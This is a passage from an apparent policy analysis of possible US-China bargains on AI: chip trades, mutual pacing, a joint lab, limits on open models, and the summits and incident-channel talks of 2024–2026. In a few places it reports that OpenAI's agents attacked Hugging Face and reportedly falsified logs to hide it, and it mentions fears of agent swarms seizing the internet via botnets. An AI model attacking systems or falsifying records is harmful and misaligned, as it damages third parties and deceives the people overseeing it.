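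Panda and McKeon suggest preparing the technical work while the political prospects still look poor, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. A Cold War precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to Steiger's *Joint Verification Experiment* (2019), Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure.

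Scientists from many countries also spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. AI moves too fast for a 20-year programme, so he suggests short cycles of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. The first exercise could use an open-weight model, because its parameters are already public and neither side could steal them. One team would try to hide a training run on a shared cluster, and the other would try to find it.

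## What Washington and Beijing could exchange

Even if negotiators found a limit that inspectors could check, they would still have to agree on what each country would give in exchange. Analysts have proposed at least five packages. In each package in the table, each country receives what the other gives, and both gain whatever safety the deal produces.

| Package | The United States gives | China gives | Likely objectors |
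|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for safety | Access to advanced chips | Commitments on AI safety | Americans who want tighter controls |
| Mutual pacing under pressure | Slower development and relief from threatened restrictions | Slower development | Chinese officials who expect to catch up, some American AI companies |
| Joint laboratory | Researchers, technology and much of its computing power | Researchers, technology and money | Security services in both countries |
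| Limits on dangerous models | Tests of its own models and a market for Chinese models that pass | Open release of models that fail | Developers and users of open models |
| Wide settlement | Looser export controls and restraint over Taiwan | Rare earths, purchases of American goods and military restraint | Taiwan and its supporters in Congress |

### Chips for safety

In the simplest exchange, Washington would relax its export controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger AI safety measures. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), written on the eve of their May 2026 summit, urged Washington to reject this trade, as it had in 2024. Singer, who works on China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment, also calls a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI neither realistic nor desirable.

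He thinks China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. If he is right about China's motives, Washington may not need to offer China chips in exchange for caution.

Another problem is that Beijing could drop a safety commitment at any time, and Washington couldn't take back the chips it had already delivered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, makes a similar objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He says Washington would be letting China catch up and then hoping that it kept its word and didn't use its new capabilities against the United States. Delivering the chips in batches would help, because China would keep needing newer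 ones. But a batch big enough to interest Beijing might also be big enough to train a frontier model.

The Trump administration has meanwhile been selling the same concession for revenue rather than safety commitments. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some advanced chips to China if 15 percent of the revenue went to the US Treasury, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). A week earlier, Matt Pottinger, who helped design Trump's first-term China policy, and others had signed an open letter calling the relaxation a strategic misstep, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that in December the administration approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 for a 25 percent share.

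Beijing did not rush to buy the chips. FDD cites reports that the Chinese authorities would limit sales of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that the United States got little in return for chips that China didn't want. Chinese companies evidently wanted them, since they smuggled them and rented them abroad, but their government may have been more worried about relying on a supplier that could cut them off. An offer of more chips might therefore be worth less to Beijing than its complaints suggest.

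The November 2026 rule on remote access has probably made such an offer more valuable. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13 percent in two weeks. Alibaba, which had rented computing power from Megaspeed, led the fall.

Many Chinese commentators see the controls as proof of hostile intent. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says US officials want to preserve American technological hegemony. Li Yong, a trade researcher, says American politicians and technology companies both see AI as the key to preserving it. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose which experts to quote, but many Americans openly say they want to keep China behind.

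If the controls are a hostile act, Beijing has no obligation to give anything in return for their removal. According to McGuire, Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva to discuss the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about the controls. Washington would expect a concession for lifting them, but Beijing would think it was only recovering something it should never have lost, so they would struggle to agree on terms.

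### Slowing down together under pressure

Simon Goldstein and Salib would offer China a different trade. They expect Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so they want Washington to seek a mutual slowdown and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get it. China would agree to slow down, and in return the United States would slow down too and not carry out the threat.

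A threat works only if the other side expects it to be carried out. Suppose China would lose 5 units by pacing and 8 under American restrictions. It would then prefer to pace. But if the United States would lose 2 from the restrictions and another 7 from Chinese retaliation, carrying out the threat would leave it 9 worse off. Beijing might then reasonably doubt the threat and refuse to pace.

The tariff war of 2025 suggests that a broad threat to trade would have this weakness. In Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), the Fudan University scholar Wu Xinbo says the United States could absorb the April escalation for less than two weeks. He says the contest changed when China restricted rare earths, metals used in products from consumer electronics to guided missiles. He argues that total trade matters less than whether a country can replace what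 it loses. Wu has reason to present this as a Chinese victory, but GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* also says Trump backed down after China retaliated effectively.

A threat to China's computing power would be better targeted. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms have, so it could not quickly replace what it lost. But Beijing could answer a restriction on chips with one on rare earths. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, adds that America's AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components.

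Carrying out a wider trade threat might also make war more likely. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China's dependence on trade gives it more to lose by invading Taiwan. If Washington cut off most of that trade, China would have less to lose. McFaul favours restricting sensitive technology while keeping most other trade.

### Whether pacing can preserve an American lead

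Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down and the United States to stay ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time to work on safety.

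Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of them is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside.

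NDTV reports that Amodei also asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November, keeps this position, describing the third step as coordinating with China on safety while maintaining export controls. It also calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he does not seem to expect to reach the top level of his own ladder.

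The New Indian Express argues that the two aims conflict. It cites a model of a two-country race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe would stop the laggard from sprinting, but having fewer chips would not. By that logic, Amodei should spend more effort persuading Beijing of the danger and less on cutting its chip supply.

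ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes the opposite view, estimating that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

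ChinaTalk also argues that a laboratory that gives up some of its chips loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. If each step takes three times as much, a laboratory that gave up two-thirds of its computing would fall back by only one step. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could regulate its own companies without a deal.

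If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could pace its AI development and still keep its lead. Combining the two in an offer to China would be much harder, because the same calculation implies that China would stay behind. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as that advantage starts to matter. Beijing would also have little reason to make concessions for an American slowdown that it expected to happen anyway.

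Amodei's plan may therefore work better as domestic regulation than as one side of a bargain. To turn it into a bargain, Washington would have to let China catch up in some respect or compensate it for staying behind. Neither president seems eager to slow down. Trump has called the alarm over AI a "hoax", and The Brussels Times notes that Xi did not agree to a slowdown when he visited Washington in September.

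### A joint laboratory

The parity argument depends on China catching up. In an earlier paper, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib propose creating parity deliberately by merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it, and it would adapt each new model into an American version and a Chinese one.

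They reject disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses. Giving up missiles frees money for housing, whereas a country that gave up frontier AI would also lose new medicines and economic growth. Because a model costs almost nothing to copy, the leading country could end its lead at any time by sharing its best model, but neither country could be sure the other was doing so. If a joint US-Chinese laboratory were the best in the world, both countries would know they had access to the frontier.

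The plan depends mostly on that last condition. Either country could take the shared model home and improve it in secret, and the laboratory would stay ahead only if it had far more talent and computing power than any such project. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden clusters. The laboratory would make cheating harder, but a country that cheated would have an excellent model to start from.

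Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. If the United States has seven units of computing power to China's one, an equal split would give each country four. The United States would have to hand over three of its seven units, or about 43 percent, which is far more than anyone has proposed transferring under chips for safety.

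Under this proposal, neither country would need to cut corners to stay ahead, and one team could closely monitor the most dangerous models. But Washington would have to treat leaks as a benefit. Goldstein and Salib want Chinese and American researchers to exchange ideas the way researchers from rival companies do at Silicon Valley house parties. ChinaTalk lists San Francisco house parties among the ways China keeps up. American agencies that accuse Chinese developers of distillation are unlikely to approve the merger.

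### Keeping dangerous models from everyone else

A deal to stop dangerous models from spreading would require less of both governments. Even McGuire, who doubts that China would keep most agreements, accepts that a biological weapon built by a terrorist using AI could be catastrophic for both countries. The nearest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not require the superpowers to cut their own forces.

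The main difficulty is open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, against these standards before release. The United States could enforce this at home by barring cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that had not passed.

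An American rule for websites could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model elsewhere, and others could spread it from a single copy. Washington therefore needs Beijing to prevent the first release, which gives China something valuable to offer. In return, Chinese models that passed could keep their American customers. MacCarthy says Airbnb reportedly uses an Alibaba model for customer service, and he cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter. He expects each country to ban the other's models if there are no security guarantees.

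China would give up some influence by limiting its open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's open models to Huawei's telecoms strategy: companies give the model away, sell the products around it and benefit when customers come to depend on them. A limit on only the most dangerous models would not affect most of this business, but the ability to find software flaws, which can make a model dangerous, also makes it useful to ordinary programmers. Developing countries that want cheap models they can run themselves would object to a broad limit, and so would American startups.

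Both governments were already moving in this direction by July 2026. MacCarthy describes Chinese plans to keep the most capable models closed and a de facto American licensing system in which officials use export controls to decide who may use a new model. Each government was acting partly out of fear of the other. An agreement would require them to give up less if they had already decided to impose similar restrictions at home.

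It would probably delay the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than prevent it, since training keeps getting cheaper and companies in other countries will eventually build similar models. A delay is still useful if banks and power companies repair their software in the meantime. Of the five packages, this one depends least on parity and requires the smallest change in what each government wants.

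### A settlement that includes Taiwan and trade

Wu's (2025) proposal in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, published in Foreign Affairs, is the widest, but it mentions AI only as a subject for strategic dialogues, alongside nuclear, space and cyber threats. He suggests no limits on models or computing power.

He would start with the economy. China would buy more American goods, and Washington would loosen its export controls and take civilian companies such as Huawei off its trade blacklist. If Washington also restricted fewer technologies, Beijing would show similar restraint over rare earths. The two could then use the trust they had built to tackle security issues.

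Wu wants Washington to accept any settlement on Taiwan that both sides of the strait accept, and to use its leverage to keep Taipei from any overt move towards independence. Beijing would make a good-faith effort to reduce its military activity around the island. In the South China Sea, he wants China not to use its military superiority to expand its control, and the United States to intervene less.

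Under this plan, Washington would trade its export controls for purchases and rare earths, so it could not offer them again for AI safety commitments. A wide settlement might still help AI talks by reducing the fear of war.

The American political scientist Charles Glaser (2015) proposed a starker exchange long before AI became central to the rivalry. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China peacefully resolved its maritime disputes and officially accepted a long-term American military role in East Asia. Glaser thought the choice between this and the alternatives was close. Taiwan's chip factories would make that choice harder today, because a concession on Taiwan could also change who controls the supply of advanced chips.

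Wu may have less reason to offer such a trade than Glaser assumed. In his Pekingnology interview, he says that nobody can stop reunification and Washington should consider how to protect its legitimate interests while it happens. A government that believed this would not concede much in return for American acceptance.

Richard Cullen, a law professor in Hong Kong, finds Wu's article thoughtful but doubts that the United States is reliable. In *Can Washington still strike a grand bargain with Beijing?*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he notes that the United States attacked Venezuela, an important Chinese partner, a few days after Wu's article came out.

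### What could break a large package

Kissinger found that linking disputes could make each of them harder to settle, and a US-China package would have more disputes to link. Suppose a deal covers AI, chips, rare earths, tariffs and Taiwan, and each has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a crisis in any given year. If the crises are independent, the chance that all five avoid one is 59 percent (0.9^5) over one year and about 21 percent over three. A deal on AI alone would have a 73 percent chance of lasting three years.

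A larger package also gives each side more to lose by breaking it, which might make both more careful. But leaders do not control every crisis. GZERO Media reports that in November 2026, an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia caused a public outcry over chip sales to China, and the administration tightened its rules days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The scandal was unrelated to AI safety, but it would have endangered any safety deal that depended on selling chips.

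American frontier AI also belongs to private companies, unlike the missiles that Nixon and Brezhnev limited. A president can restrict what companies export, but would probably need legislation to set the pace of their research. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies faces legal obstacles and would need government support, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver. His November essay proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full AI self-improvement.

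The companies have money at stake too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to go public. Ma makes the same complaint in China's Global Times, writing that each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have resisted a slowdown, and their reasons are as much commercial as philosophical, according to The Brussels Times.

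Because of these interests, Beijing can dismiss an American pacing proposal as a business strategy, and Washington can't assume its own companies will cooperate, even if the warnings are right. Singer still wants the government to work closely with the companies in any talks, because they know the technology best and can help officials avoid giving away secrets. Chinese companies are often private too, but Beijing already reviews AI services before release, so it should be able to impose a deal more easily.

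A deal also might not outlast the government that signed it. Wu himself describes two earlier US-China understandings that collapsed, one when the Soviet Union disintegrated and the other during Trump's first term. Export policy has changed even faster, with the same administration loosening chip controls in August 2025 and tightening them 15 months later. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more controls and the argument over them to last into the 2028 presidential election. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes Washington as choosing between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and rates a middle course as more likely than either. Beijing would be unwise to give up anything permanent in return for a concession that Washington could soon reverse.

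Other countries have their own objections. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models, with outside review. They also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. China and the United States did not sign. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* warns that the two countries' private talks could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. India, which took part in neither the declaration nor the talks, has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries.

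Washington and Beijing could agree to limit their own training runs without involving other countries. But they would need other governments' help to stop dangerous models from spreading, because chips pass through Singapore and Malaysia and developers elsewhere can build on open models. Those governments would have less reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing. The Tribune also expects competition for markets to limit how far Washington and Beijing can collude, which gives countries like India some leverage.

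### Narrow talks with maximum pressure

McGuire rejects all large packages for now. He wants talks limited to AI safety, paired with a "maximum pressure" campaign to close every loophole in the export controls. He thinks China worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, so it won't accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up.

He also thinks Chinese strategists have drawn their own lesson from the Cold War. Leading military writers in China describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports a similar view from Beijing. When its writer cited US-Soviet nuclear coordination as a precedent, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet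 Union."

McGuire believes that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or even 24. He says models double in capability every four months, so an eight-month lead is a fourfold gap and a 24-month lead would be a 64-fold gap. He argues that a frightened China would then accept an agreement even if it limited the United States only modestly, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating. Anthropic has likewise argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

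This is nearly the reverse of the parity argument, and Cold War history partly supports it. The Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the test ban while it was far behind, but it did not accept the missile freeze that Washington proposed in 1964. Pressure might therefore get China to agree to a narrow safety agreement but not to a ceiling.

McGuire also doesn't explain why the United States would agree to limit itself if it were two years ahead. Its leaders might decide they no longer needed a deal. And if China felt that threatened, it might resort to sabotage or restrict rare earth exports before it tried to negotiate.

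The lead would take time to build. If tighter controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, China's lag would grow by one month every two months, so it would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18. Amodei's worst fears are about the next six to 12 months.

Singer agrees with McGuire that the talks should be narrow and that chips should not be traded for safety, but he does not make the talks depend on a larger lead. He wants the two countries to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data from models. Neither country would have to give up chips or slow its training runs, so they could begin while they still disagreed about other issues.

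## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

By early December 2026, China and the United States had not agreed to anything as ambitious as these packages. In two and a half years of meetings, they had agreed on a commitment about nuclear weapons, a plan to warn each other about AI incidents, and a dialogue. None of it is legally binding. They also rarely publish joint texts about AI. Each issues its own summary of a meeting, so outsiders have to compare the two to work out what they agreed.

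### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Fudan University traces the official talks to Biden and Xi's San Francisco summit in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire recalls that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The official accounts fit his description. The White House said its delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its side objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. The two governments issued no joint statement, and the delegations did not meet again.

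Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account of the meeting contained the same commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022, so the main achievement in Lima was that China joined them.

Neither government gave up much by making the commitment, because neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow this scenario but have not formally promised to renounce such systems. The Lima wording also doesn't define human control, so it would still be met if a president had ten minutes to approve a strike recommended by an AI system.

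Perry World House nonetheless thinks nuclear weapons may be the most promising area for agreements on AI. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement reached now could influence military uses that are still taking shape, despite the common criticism that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. AI's commercial origins may also help, since companies already publish some of their testing practices and governments could refer to these without exposing secret programmes.

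The AI talks then stopped for about a year and a half. The two governments had also met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. By then, new American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, as Singer recounted just before the summit.

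Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the "two leading AI powers" should work together on developing and governing the technology. Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. "Protocols" suggests agreed procedures, but the Chinese spokesperson announced only a dialogue.

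The summit also came as trade tensions were easing. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Washington had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict limits on the most advanced ones. China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. The two governments may therefore have resumed AI talks as much because of this trade truce as because of any new fear of the technology.

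### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Erica Lonergan reports in War on the Rocks. He evidently did not think the proposal required parity.

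China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement assigns AI to senior officials who can reach their presidents quickly. But the same officials negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily delay work on AI safety. The arrangement also doesn't guarantee that anyone at the talks understands how the models work.

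After the summit, each government published its own version of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
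| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI. The two versions otherwise match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording.

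China's separate account of the presidents' conversation went a little further, saying that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan notes the resemblance to the Lima commitment, though the new statement is much broader and therefore vaguer. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

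In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems but warned against illusions about their differences.

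### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. A day after the meeting, the United States had not published its account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

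In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed at the meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

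Bessent's two phrases would also have very different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If a human had to take part in every military decision, navies might have to change how they use such weapons, at least if the software counted as AI. If the rule covered only major actions, they could carry on as before, and so could an army whose drones choose their own targets. Later in the interview Bessent used a third version, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, which both presidents would probably want anyway.

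If Bessent described the conversation accurately, the understanding extends the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons to conventional ones. But the evidence for this is Bessent's memory of the conversation, and neither government has publicly told its armed forces to change what they do. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi didn't mention military decisions in it.

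Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. Unless governments specify which decisions people must make, he argues, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. Merely requiring a human to be involved would not prevent this.

Trump meanwhile told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. His remarks suggest that he would resist an international inspectorate, and probably any limit on how fast American companies develop AI, but they don't rule out a bilateral warning channel.

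### The three-power nuclear statement

On the same day, Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The three announced a new dialogue about lowering nuclear risks and stopping nuclear weapons from spreading. They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed that statement in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

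The Arms Control Association reports that the statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Its other main points concerned the United Nations, petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The statement therefore adds nothing to the record on AI, but it is relevant to whether China will discuss limits with stronger rivals.

Before the meeting, Xi repeated that all countries should eventually destroy their nuclear weapons. He did not repeat China's usual position that it will not take part in arms control until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. That may be a sign of flexibility, though Trump that morning described a Chinese position closer to the usual one. He said that when he asks China to stop building warheads, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his. On the figures given earlier, that cut would leave the United States with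 about 1,700 warheads to China's 600. If Trump reported the exchange correctly, China wants a smaller gap before it accepts a ceiling but does not insist on equality.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

Taiwan's United Daily News reported after the Shenzhen summit that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It said officials were preparing the talks within the trade consultations and had discussed the agenda and participants several times. That report is the only source for the date, and it is unclear whether the talks took place.

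The Taiwanese report, published two days after the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen, described the dialogue as still to come, so that conversation probably did not fulfil the promise of an exchange by November. If the talks did miss that deadline, the delay would not prove much, since diplomats often miss such dates, but it would be a poor sign for a process whose only firm commitment so far has been to meet again.

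### Why Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building

Lonergan considers the September agreements confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Unlike SALT I, which despite its gaps limited how many launchers each side could have, the AI agreements set no limits on what either country can build.

She thinks both governments face a trade-off. AI could help their armed forces gather intelligence, choose targets, direct units and handle routine office work, so neither wants to fall behind. But both have nuclear weapons, and they worry about mistakes as AI enters their decisions. In a 2021 paper on military AI, the Chinese government warned that the technology could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A confidence-building measure suits both governments because it can reduce the chance of a misunderstanding without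 requiring them to give up the military advantages.

The two armed forces already have similar arrangements. Their navies meet under a 1998 maritime agreement. They held working group meetings in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November, where they also reviewed how both sides had followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These arrangements do not limit the size of either navy, but officers on both sides know which encounters the rules cover and whom they will meet to discuss them. The AI channel does not yet have equivalent arrangements.

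### What an incident channel needs

The planned channel will be harder to make work than the 1963 hotline, to which people often compare it. The hotline carried messages between two leaders about whatever they chose to discuss. An AI channel is supposed to carry warnings about particular events, which officials must be able to recognise and find out about in time.

The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that incidents fall into two broad categories, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that had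 ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. Even this may be difficult for two governments that cannot settle on a name for the technology. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. Beijing might therefore want to count AI-generated political material as an incident, and Washington would almost certainly refuse.

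The governments also need a threshold for sending a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose agents from one country break into systems in the other 200 times a year, and two of these break-ins cause serious harm. If unauthorised access were the threshold, there would be about four warnings a week, which the recipient might start to ignore. If serious harm were the threshold, there would be two a year, but each might arrive after the damage was done.

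Washington can warn Beijing about an incident only if an American company has told it what happened. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even with such rules, a company may not know that its own agents are responsible. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, the company did not conclude until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital network, Beijing could have spent a week wondering whether the United States was behind the attack. VOA reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which would make a later explanation harder to believe.

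No definition or threshold would prove that an incident was an accident. The Straits Times cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it included details the recipient could check, such as the addresses the agents were using or a time by which the company would shut them down. Those details could reveal how a laboratory works, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

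Finally, someone has to receive the warning, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would also need authority to wake officials. Public statements do not say who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

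A named recipient also has to be willing to answer. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States, including maritime talks, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to withhold communication to show displeasure. The United States has done this too, breaking off strategic stability talks with Russia after it invaded Ukraine. A channel that either side closes in a crisis would be useless when the two countries most needed it. They might be less tempted to close one that is run by technical staff and kept separate from summits and trade talks.

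### What the record says about parity

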